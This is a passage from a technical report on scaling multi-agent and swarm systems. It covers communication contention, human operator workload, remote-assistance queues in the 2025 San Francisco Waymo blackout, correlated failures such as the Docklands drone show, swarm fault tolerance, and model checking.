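If Cruise's revised account is right, a limit on fleet size would only partly address the problem. A smaller fleet would have left fewer cars queued behind the first, but the festival crowd's phones would have loaded the network just as heavily. A trial of the whole fleet on an ordinary evening would not have revealed the delay. Cruise also said many of its riders that night were festival-goers, which concentrated its cars in a congested area. If so, the festival increased both the load on the network and the cars' need for help.

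Cruise had told federal regulators that its planned purpose-built car would carry SIM cards for all three major carriers. This protects against a fault in one carrier's network, but it helps less when a crowd's phones congest all three networks.

### Local messaging as a remedy

If contention arises because every agent must hear every other agent, one remedy is to let each agent communicate only with its neighbours. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini describe such a swarm in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and a list of its neighbours, and other robots do not relay the message. They argue that the number of neighbours a real robot can have is physically limited, and is the same in a swarm of 100 as in one of 10,000. Total traffic then grows only in proportion to the swarm's size, and the traffic around any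 one robot need not grow.

In Gupta and Kumar's analysis, nodes that communicate only with nearby nodes can all maintain the same rate, however many nodes there are. But in their model, nodes get closer together as their number rises and shorten their radio range to match. With a fixed range, each node's number of neighbours depends on density.

In the earlier example of 100 drones hovering over one hectare, each had about 28 neighbours within 30 metres. If that is also their radio range and each sends 16,000 bits a second, a drone and its neighbours use 46% of the channel around it. The channel would be full at about 220 drones. Over ten hectares, the limit would be about 2,200. These figures are averages, so a cluster of drones would fill the channel around it at a lower total. They also hold only if transmissions cause no interference beyond 30 metres. If interference reaches 60 metres,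 a drone near the middle of a one-hectare field competes with almost all the others, and the limit there falls most of the way back to 62.

Physical spacing limits how many neighbours a robot can have, but that limit can be far too high to protect the channel. In the DARPA exercise with drones and ground robots, drones had to be at least 2 metres apart at launch. At that spacing, up to about 800 drones fit inside a circle with a radius of 30 metres, but the channel can serve only 62. In Winfield and colleagues' system, each message lists all the sender's neighbours, so adding neighbours makes messages longer as well as more numerous, and doubling the number of neighbours can nearly quadruple the traffic.

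Density can rise during a mission even if nobody adds a robot. Winfield and colleagues describe a swarm that must surround an object, such as a chemical hazard, and this task draws the robots together. The robots' movement also depends on their radio connections. If a robot loses its connection to a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours are still connected to that neighbour, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns round. Once a robot has sensed the object, any lost connection makes it turn. If contention blocked a neighbour's messages for long enough to count as a lost connection, robots in the densest part of the swarm would turn as though they were at its edge.

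Winfield and colleagues' hazard analysis covers the failure of a robot's radio but not congestion on a shared channel. They assume that the swarm has no system-wide components, so internal faults can occur only in individual robots. But neighbouring robots share airtime. An approval that relied on local messaging would therefore need to limit how many robots may be within radio range of one another, as well as the total number.

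Some messages, above all an order to stop, also have to reach the whole group. The channel can carry these messages if they are rare. Having each of 100 drones repeat a 200-byte order once takes 160 milliseconds of airtime on the example channel, even if no two drones can transmit at the same time. The order gets through quickly only if routine position reports leave that much airtime free.

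## Operator workload

An order to stop a swarm has to come from a person who has noticed a problem. Operator workload is how much supervising the agents demands of the people responsible for them. It depends on how often the agents need attention and how long each problem takes to handle.

An operator's workload can fall as the number of agents per operator rises, although people often use that ratio as a stand-in for workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the workload of swarm commanders in the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. In one session a commander had 26 simulated vehicles, and 9.5% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. Three days later the same commander had more than 80 real vehicles, and the figure was 0.5%.

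### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many similar robots one person can handle. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, trace it to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to the robot. If each robot runs for 98 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help 49 others while the first one runs, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 50. Halving the interaction time, perhaps with a better screen layout, would raise the fan-out to 99.

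Measured values are usually much lower. Taranta and colleagues cite one study in which a person could command 8 to 12 robots, and another, by Cummings and coworkers, in which operators without route-planning and obstacle-avoidance software could supervise only a few drones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal limit impractical because the number of robots one person can manage varies so widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

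The formula assumes that each robot's need for help does not depend on the others. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing on the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and keep it straight, so neither vehicle can go unattended for long, however capable it is alone.

Robots with separate jobs can also get in each other's way. If each robot needs two minutes of help every 100 minutes, and each pair of robots block each other once every 2,000 minutes and need two minutes of help to sort it out, an operator with ten robots is busy about a quarter of the time. Extrapolating from that gives a fan-out of about 41, but the operator can't keep up with even 30 robots, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of robots.

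The formula also uses averages, so it treats the robots as if they needed help one at a time. If all 50 robots in the first example stop at once, the last one waits 98 minutes for help.

### Commanding with prepared plans

An operator who steers each robot separately has more work with every robot added. The alternative is to give one order to many robots. Taranta and colleagues describe an approach called Playbook, named after the set plays of a sports team. The operator picks a play from a library and adjusts it, and software adapts it to the situation.

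Adams's team used a similar method in OFFSET. Before a mission, planners wrote a plan in phases, each made up of "tactics" such as surveying the outside of a building. When the vehicles were switched on, software matched them to roles in the plan. The commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset, then triggered a phase with a single action, and the vehicles planned their own routes. For tactics outside the plan, the commander could name a building and let a central program choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras or other equipment.

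With this method, the operator's effort depends mainly on the number of orders. The second OFFSET team, described by Taranta and colleagues, could send out all its available vehicles using nine tactics and 14 markings, such as zones and routes, sketched on a map. Three fixed-wing aircraft went first to scan the whole site, quadcopters followed a minute later, and ground robots a minute after that.

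A prepared plan saves less effort when something unforeseen happens. One commander in Adams and colleagues' study said there was no real way to amend a plan in response to new intelligence or threats, so the commanders had to issue new tactics by hand. They also had to nudge vehicles that stayed blocked, send them home or give them new destinations.

The same commander felt "red lined" when automatic selection became unsafe. The program assigned real and simulated drones without distinguishing between them, but at one point the commander had to pick only simulated ones from the staging area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing there. Selecting drones by hand meant that the workload again grew with the number of vehicles.

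### One commander and a hundred vehicles

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Their evidence comes from two commanders over 12 shifts in November 2021. Four of the shifts used only simulated vehicles because of rain. The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured noise in the room.

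Software used these signals to estimate the cognitive, physical, speech and auditory parts of the workload. It added a visual part and combined all five into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. The share rose to 16% during a 35-minute period on the day official visitors came to watch, when the commander sent out 74 real vehicles. The team wanted to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles moving as possible, so the commander began clearing blocked vehicles early instead of waiting for them to free themselves, as a commander normally would.

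The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and occurred the following day, while the mobile network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue tactics to 30 simulated vehicles. Communication trouble can therefore add to workload even when few vehicles are active. On another occasion, the position data lagged by at least half a minute, and a commander who kept issuing orders described this as "flying blind".

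The 3% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the visual part of the workload score could not rise with the number of vehicles. The researchers expected vision to be a main source of workload, but they couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise. However, stress seems to have inflated the physical part of the score.

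How a score of 60 affects performance is also unclear. One commander accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates, yet did not recall ever being too overloaded to perform well. The threshold may have been too low for this job, or the commander may not have noticed the effects. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years, so a newly trained soldier might reach overload sooner.

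Vehicle counts also need careful interpretation, because most of those above 100 include simulated vehicles, which cannot block one another or fall out of the sky. The largest real group, with 140 vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders, who divided the site between them. The researchers monitored one of them, and none of the workload estimates for that shift indicated overload. That commander felt that sharing the job had lightened it. The other felt busier, because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what. Doubling the number of operators may therefore not double the number of vehicles they can manage.

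### The second OFFSET team

Taranta and colleagues report a larger number from the same exercise, 174 real vehicles (84 in the air and 90 on the ground) controlled by one operator with a laptop and mouse. Shifts lasted up to three and a half hours.

This operator had help from a commander who decided what the swarm should do, a "health engineer" who watched the network and fixed faults remotely, and a field officer who ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff. Counting everyone, there were about 14 vehicles per person. The team had divided the jobs this way over several exercises, based on how much one person could handle.

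The vehicles also did only part of the planned mission. Errors in sensing and positioning kept the ground robots from entering buildings reliably, so the team mostly carried out the first phase, deployment and surveillance. Hardware faults and gaps in the automation sometimes left vehicles idle because the operator could not give the swarm new work. The result shows that one person, supported by a dozen colleagues, can start and direct a survey by 174 vehicles. Because the team did not measure workload, the result does not show how close that person was to a limit.

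### When the swarm changes size

Vehicles fail, return for new batteries or join late, so an operator's group can change size during a shift. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

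In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched clips of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. For each number of drones, the researchers compared the answers people gave after a clip with more drones, fewer drones or the same number.

After a small increase in group size, people generally reported the same workload as when the size had not changed, or less. After a small decrease, they reported the same or more, as if some of the earlier strain had carried over. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the group grew by eight, accuracy fell below its usual level for that size, and when it shrank by eight, accuracy improved. After these larger changes, the differences in reported workload had largely disappeared.

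Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change "shocks" people into a mental reset. The samples are small and the effects modest, and software could mostly do the job of watching for a missing drone. Still, the second study gives reason for caution about relying on operators' own ratings, because after a jump of eight drones, people made more mistakes without reporting more workload than usual for a group of that size.

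### A queue for help

Robotaxis mostly drive themselves and request human help when their software is uncertain. Suppose ten operators serve 400 vehicles. Each vehicle requests help every 100 minutes on average, and each request takes an operator two minutes. Four requests then arrive per minute and the operators can handle five, so they are busy 80% of the time. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is under half a minute.

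If a shared event, such as a power cut, doubles the request rate to eight a minute, the operators answer only five of them and the backlog at first grows by three a minute. Growth then slows, but only because waiting vehicles make no new requests. About 60 vehicles are waiting after half an hour and about 100 after an hour. If the event continues, the queue levels off at around 140 vehicles, more than a third of the fleet, and each vehicle waits 28 minutes. If the event ends after an hour, the operators need roughly another hour to clear the queue.

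A trial with ten vehicles and one operator would show none of this.

| | Trial | Full service |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 | 400 |
| Operators | 1 | 10 |
| Normal requests per minute | 0.1 | 4 |
| Requests the operators can handle per minute | 0.5 | 5 |
| Time operators are busy | 20% | 80% |
| Requests per minute after doubling | 0.2 | 8 |
| Initial growth of the backlog | none | 3 per minute |

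Requests would have to become five times as frequent to fill the operator's time in the trial, but only 25% more frequent in the full service.

Part of the difference is that the trial has four times as many operators per vehicle. But a trial with 40 vehicles and one operator would mislead in a different way. A lone operator who is busy 80% of the time keeps vehicles waiting several minutes on an ordinary day, whereas someone in a team of ten is often free. The full service would then seem to work better than the trial, and its owner might conclude that it was safe to expand. The weakness would appear only if the testers made many vehicles request help at once.

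To keep operators at 80% workload during the event, the company would need 20 of them, half of whom would have little to do on a normal day. It could instead reduce how often the vehicles request help. The calculation also omits the further requests that can arise when a stopped car blocks others.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The agents give advice and do not drive the cars. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests caused a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

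According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest.

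Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure seems to count each stop as a separate vehicle.

Seven thousand crossings over those 11 hours would average about 11 a minute across the whole fleet, but that average is a poor guide to the peak load. Waymo hasn't published how many of the crossings prompted a request, and it didn't explain why the surge came roughly five hours after the first signals failed.

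The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), writing also for the city's emergency services, counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. The agency believes its records understate the problem, because staff put emergency duties ahead of paperwork.

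The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests for remote help had also delayed answers on the hotline. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which is consistent with a backlog that takes time to clear.

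Some of the cars were blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Answering requests in the order they arrive could waste a remote agent's time on a car that other cars are still blocking.

Waymo's explanation is largely about scale. It had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it said it was "refining them to match our current scale". It has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. It also told the March hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for prioritising problems.

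Marking a region in this way should help with the next blackout, provided that someone recognises it quickly. It also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution, so the cars' own judgement at dark junctions matters more. (Human advice can be wrong as well. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.)

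Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand some proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than another blackout because it could block roads and damage the phone network as well as knock out traffic signals, so a fix for dark signals would meet only part of the demand for help.

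San Francisco's transportation agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet. The California Public Utilities Commission did ask Waymo in May 2026 about its procedures for major disruptions. It approved the company's expansion to more of California in August, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

Waymo (2026) disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, close to the 40 in the queue example. At the March hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles or to say when it would add capacity. Markey's office asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. Without that rate and the time each request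 takes, a regulator cannot tell whether Waymo's agents are normally busy 20% of the time or 80%.

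## Correlated failures

Correlated failures occur together more often than independent failures would. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, many of Waymo's cars requested help at the same time because they had all encountered dark traffic signals and followed the same rule for handling them.

Failures can coincide in two ways. A common cause can disable many agents directly, as when a faulty update grounds every drone that runs it. A failure can also spread from agent to agent, as when a falling drone hits the one below. Spacing the drones further apart would limit these collisions but would not protect against a faulty update.

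A partial failure in a single agent can do similar harm, because the functions that still work can hold back its healthy neighbours. For example, a robot whose wheels have stopped but whose radio still works may keep the rest of its group waiting nearby.

### Redundancy and the k-out-of-N model

Redundancy means having more agents than a task needs, so that the group can lose some and still finish. Engineers call such a group a k-out-of-N system, because it works as long as at least k of its N agents work. If each agent fails during a mission with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the mission succeeds is

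R = Σ C(N, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly i agents keep working.

Suppose 100 agents each fail independently in 1% of missions, and a mission needs at least 90 of them. On average one agent fails per mission, and the mission fails only if 11 or more do. The probability of that is about six in a billion.

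That figure depends on multiplying 0.01 by itself 11 times, which is valid only if one agent's failure leaves the others' chances unchanged.

### The beta-factor model

The usual correction for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes as the most common model of its kind. It splits each agent's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

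Some of an agent's failures affect that agent alone, and the rest come from a shared cause that disables every agent at once. β is the fraction of the agent's failures due to the shared cause.

If β is 5% in the example, the shared cause occurs in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of missions, or one in 2,000. The group is now about 80,000 times as likely to lose a mission, although each agent is as reliable as before. Sending 20 more agents would not reduce the risk below one in 2,000, because the shared cause would disable them too.

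A hundred test missions would have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.9995^100) of revealing this cause. The developer would need about 6,000 missions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Tests with a smaller group are even less informative. The table compares how often missions fail in two groups that can each lose a tenth of their agents.

| | 10 agents, mission needs 9 | 100 agents, mission needs 90 |
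|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 234 | 6 in a billion |
| 5% of failures from a shared cause | 1 in 229 | 1 in 2,000 |

A group of ten agents has only one spare, so most lost missions result from two agents failing independently, and the shared cause makes almost no difference. An engineer who assumed independence would expect the group of 100 to lose missions nearly 700,000 times less often than the group of ten, but the actual improvement would be less than ninefold.

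The model is crude because, as Rausand points out, it cannot represent a cause that disables several agents but not all of them. In the example, a cause that disabled 30 agents would end the mission as surely as one that disabled 100, while one that disabled five usually would not.

### How common shared causes are

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items did. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location. A swarm of identical robots has most of these. (Software agents built on the same language model have a similar weakness, because they can make the same error.)

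Failures with a shared cause do not always happen at the same time. In Rausand's example, humid air in a room makes all the gas detectors there more likely to fail, but they may fail a long time apart. A log of such failures could look like a series of unrelated faults.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β. The answers give values between 0.5% and 10%, which in the example would mean losing between one mission in 20,000 and one in 1,000.

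Field data suggest that engineers have often set β too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommended β values of 11% to 20% for equipment such as valves and fire detectors, where an industry handbook from 2013 had used 5% to 7%. With β at 15%, the group of 100 agents would lose one mission in about 670.

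Valves are only a rough guide to drones, and the rates varied widely even between the six installations. But the valves were familiar equipment with long maintenance records, and developers of a new swarm have much less data.

### The Docklands drone show

On 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* attributes the losses to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The crew's last reading, taken on the ground 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres per second, but gusts had already exceeded the limit.

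The drones met stronger wind as they climbed. About 20 seconds after the launch command, the wind had reached 9.9 metres per second and 85 drones were showing errors. The drones flew on automatically towards the show area, where the wind reached 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the limit. At one point, 397 drones were out of position.

The wind was a common cause, but the failure also spread through collisions. The drones followed stored paths about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so drones that dropped from the upper layers hit those below. The pilot ordered all the drones to hold position. Most then sank into the harbour because their motors could not both hold position in that wind and keep them in the air.

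The pilot knew the readings came from ground level and conditions higher up were likely to be worse. The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence, and the answer was "terrified". The copilot said the wind had died down. The ATSB found that extra work and pressure to go ahead had probably contributed to the decision to launch. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, and the pilot had spent 18 of the 30 minutes before launch moving the show's flight paths away from a boat's mast.

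Neither crew member knew that the control computer displayed the wind speed the drones were encountering. A software update had added the display a few months earlier, but the software did not alert the crew when the wind exceeded the limit or enforce that limit. The company's wind plan also allowed the crew to send up a single drone first to test conditions, but the pilot did not know this. The ATSB considers it highly likely that a test drone would have encountered the same wind as the full group.

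Past success was little help in predicting the accident. The pilot had flown 32 training flights and shows, with up to 1,050 drones, and the company had never had to cancel a show because of wind. The night before, the crew had planned to test the show with ten drones, mainly to look for radio interference. The wind was too strong, so they only hovered the drones at 10 metres, which went well.

A smaller show would have lost fewer drones, but the wind would have been just as dangerous to each of them. The size of the group mattered more for the emergency procedures, which suited independent failures that happen one at a time. If a drone's autopilot failed, the pilot was supposed to recall that drone and, if necessary, fly it back by hand. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at once, but that night there were up to ten. Recalling all 500 drones together would probably have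 caused more collisions, because they could not avoid one another on the way back.

### Automatic recovery that spreads failures

Recovery can spread failures. *Robustness Assurance for Systems at Scale* (Goodenough, 2011) describes a communications network in which one node had a hardware fault, recovered, and announced its return by sending a call request to a second node. The second node began updating its table of working nodes. Two more requests arrived during the update and corrupted some of its data, so it shut down. Its backup ran the same software and failed too.

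The second node restarted quickly and announced its own return. Its messages reached some other nodes while they were updating their tables, and those nodes went down as well. Eventually the nodes were failing and restarting so rapidly that they spent nearly all their processing time updating tables.

Every node restarted and announced its return, as its specification required. The underlying bug appeared only when requests arrived in quick succession during an update. This was very unlikely for any one message, but not across a large network. Goodenough argues that designers build automatic recovery for small systems, and that in larger ones it can flood the network with unproductive traffic and prevent the system from recovering.

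Failures that die out in a small network can multiply in a larger one. Suppose a restarting node contacts every other node, and each message has a 2% chance of making its receiver fail and restart. In a network of ten nodes, each restart causes 0.18 further failures on average, so the failures soon die out. In a network of 100, each restart causes about two, and those two cause about four. The turning point is 51 nodes, where each restart causes an average of one further failure. Trials with ten nodes would mostly show failures that cleared up on their own, which could be mistaken for proof that the recovery system works.

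Goodenough suggests limiting how fast nodes can restart or send status messages, and designing them to cope better with inconsistent data.

Google Cloud had a related failure on 12 June 2025, when a policy change triggered faulty code in a service that checks customers' requests. Google had introduced the code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that smaller regions recovered fairly quickly once engineers had disabled the code.

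In some larger regions, so many tasks restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed. According to Google's account, reposted by its customer Ventrata, the tasks lacked "randomized exponential backoff", which would have made each task wait a random, increasingly long time before each retry. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover while engineers limited the restarts.

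### Half-working robots

Researchers have often claimed that swarms tolerate failures well because they have many members and no leader. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) largely supported this view in *Safety in Numbers*. They studied the kind of radio-linked swarm described under communication contention, which travels to an object and surrounds it. They worked out how each of six possible robot faults would affect five group behaviours.

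Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and nine had minor effects. The other six had serious effects, and all involved a robot that could no longer move but was still on the radio network. Such a robot anchors the swarm because the others try to stay connected to it. A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because the others drove around it. Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness, which comes "for free" with the design, but that safety-critical swarms would need protection against partial failures.

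One of their calculations pointed to a problem with larger groups. It assumed that a single anchored robot is enough to stop the swarm, which otherwise fails only if every robot dies. If each robot has a 0.1% chance of becoming an anchor and a 10% chance of failing completely, the swarm's reliability is

R = (1 − 0.001)^N − 0.1^N

The swarm's reliability is highest with three or four robots and falls to about 90% with 100, because each added robot could fail and anchor the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "health warning" to this result, and their swarm needs more than four robots to work properly.

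### Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment

*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2012) challenged the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default. Bjerknes and Winfield had ten e-pucks (small two-wheeled robots) travel as a group towards an infrared beacon.

Each robot steers away from neighbours that come too close. If it has not needed to do so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the group. Its sensor detects whether the beacon's light is reaching it but not where the light comes from. The robots at the front are in the light and keep slightly further from their neighbours than the shaded robots behind them do. This difference moves the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The group needs at least five robots to move this way.

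The researchers then made one or two robots fail during the journey, either completely or only in the motors. A robot with dead motors still flashes the infrared signal that attracts its neighbours, so it holds the group back. The researchers ran each case ten times and measured the "self-repair time", which is how long the rest of the swarm took to escape the failed robots' influence.

| Failure | Average self-repair time |
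|---|---|
| Baseline (a failed robot that doesn't slow the swarm) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, complete failure | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, complete failure | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds |

With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

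Bjerknes and Winfield used the k-out-of-N formula to estimate what would happen in larger swarms. They set k at 90% of N because the swarm had always recovered when one robot in ten lost its motors, but not always when two did. They assumed that a robot works for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots. The chance that a robot is still working after t hours is then e^(−t/8).

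The value used for t was the self-repair time after a motor failure, which is the time the swarm takes to leave the failed robot behind. In a swarm of this kind with N robots, the diameter is proportional to √N and the speed to 1/√N. A larger swarm therefore has further to travel and moves more slowly, so its self-repair time grows in proportion to N, at 87.9 seconds per robot.

Bjerknes and Winfield put the swarm's reliability at about 0.9 with 20 robots and 0.5 with 40. Their formula gives the other values in this table.

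| Robots | Self-repair time | Robots expected to fail in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 3% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 44 minutes | 9% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 11% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 73 minutes | 14% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26% | near 0 |

The swarm can tolerate the loss of one robot in ten at any size, but the share of robots that fail while it is recovering rises with the size of the swarm and passes 10% at about 35 robots. In a large enough swarm, robots fail faster than the others can leave them behind, and the group stops. The formula treats all failures as independent, so a swarm could become less reliable as it grows even if its failures had no shared causes.

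More dependable robots would postpone the decline. If each robot ran for an average of 24 hours before failing instead of eight, a swarm could grow to about 70 robots instead of 20 before its reliability fell below 0.9.

The figures for larger swarms are extrapolated from failure trials with only ten robots, assuming that a larger swarm keeps its circular shape and can still tolerate one failure in ten. The calculation also treats every failure as a motor failure, which is the worst case. Bjerknes and Winfield accept that the true reliability at a given size may be somewhat higher or lower, but they have no doubt that this swarm would stop working at some size. They also say that a single counterexample disproves the general claim that swarms are robust and scalable.

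The result depends on recovery slowing down as the group grows, so how far it applies to other swarms is less certain. Robots that can each do the whole task alone, such as collecting items, don't need a minimum number of partners, although a broken robot can still get in the way.

### Repair, removal and maintenance

Developers can test whether failed robots hinder the rest of the swarm. *Swarm Performance Indicators* proposes comparing a swarm that contains some failed robots with the same swarm after those robots are removed. If the swarm performs better without them, it is not tolerant of that fault.

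Bjerknes and Winfield thought that large swarms would need something like an immune system, so that robots could detect and respond to faulty neighbours. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, including Bjerknes and Winfield, proposed one in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016). It imitates the formation of granulomas, clusters of immune cells that contain an infection, and they report that it lets a swarm recover from certain failures, including partial ones. A thesis, *Immune-inspired self-healing swarm robotic systems*, tested this kind of self-healing in simulation on the beacon task, with robots that were losing energy, a fault that may be easier to fix than a jammed motor.

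Other swarms are designed to reorganise when robots fail. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), robots form a temporary hierarchy with one robot as its "brain", and others can take over if it fails. In simulations with 65 robots, those that still worked and were not stuck reorganised after heavy losses in every trial.

O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, objects that most current robots cannot repair themselves or one another in the field. Shutting down a faulty robot completely is simpler and stops it from acting as an anchor, but it remains an obstacle. Working robots spend extra time getting around it, so they are more likely to break down nearby and make the obstacle bigger. In O'Keeffe's simulations, clusters of dead robots formed even in open space, and in narrow corridors they could block the way entirely.

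His alternative is predictive maintenance, in which a robot returns to base for servicing while it can still drive. He compared this with shutting robots down and sending replacements, in simulated groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots whose motors and sensors gradually wore out. When software had to detect the wear from the robots' behaviour, groups with predictive maintenance collected at least 64% more items in every setting except one with a group of five, which was too small for its navigation method to work properly.

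Much of that advantage came from the timing of the detections. The software tended to detect faults early, which suits maintenance, but under a shutdown policy it means switching off robots that could have kept working. Predictive maintenance usually came within a few per cent of a shutdown policy with perfect detection and the best possible timing, though results outside the group of five ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. Maintenance also saves robots that a shutdown policy would abandon, but it requires a safe route back to base and cannot prevent sudden failures such as a robot getting stuck.

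Faults that come and go are harder to handle, because a robot may seem healthy when its neighbours check it. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) found no existing swarm methods focused on detecting and recovering from such faults, and proposed one.

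## Proofs that hold for any number of agents

Bjerknes and Winfield used trials with ten robots to estimate how a hundred would fare. A mathematical proof could replace such an estimate if it covered every group size at once. But as Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, engineers can verify a system with a given number of agents and still be unable to draw any conclusion about the same system with more.

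### Model checking and state explosion

Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a design has a certain property. An engineer describes the design as a machine with a finite number of states and writes the property in a logical language. A program called a model checker then examines every state the design can reach, under every possible order of events. If the property fails, the checker can usually produce the sequence of events that led to the failure.

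Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the example of trains on circular tracks that all pass through one tunnel, which has room for a single train. Each train is waiting at the tunnel, inside it, or elsewhere on its track. When the traffic light is green, any waiting train may enter, which turns the light red. The light turns green again when that train leaves. The property to prove is, in effect, that two trains are never in the tunnel together.

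With n trains and a green light, each train is either waiting or away, which gives 2^n combinations. With a red light, any one of the n trains is in the tunnel and each of the others is waiting or away, which gives n × 2^(n − 1) more. The total is

(n + 2) × 2^(n − 1)

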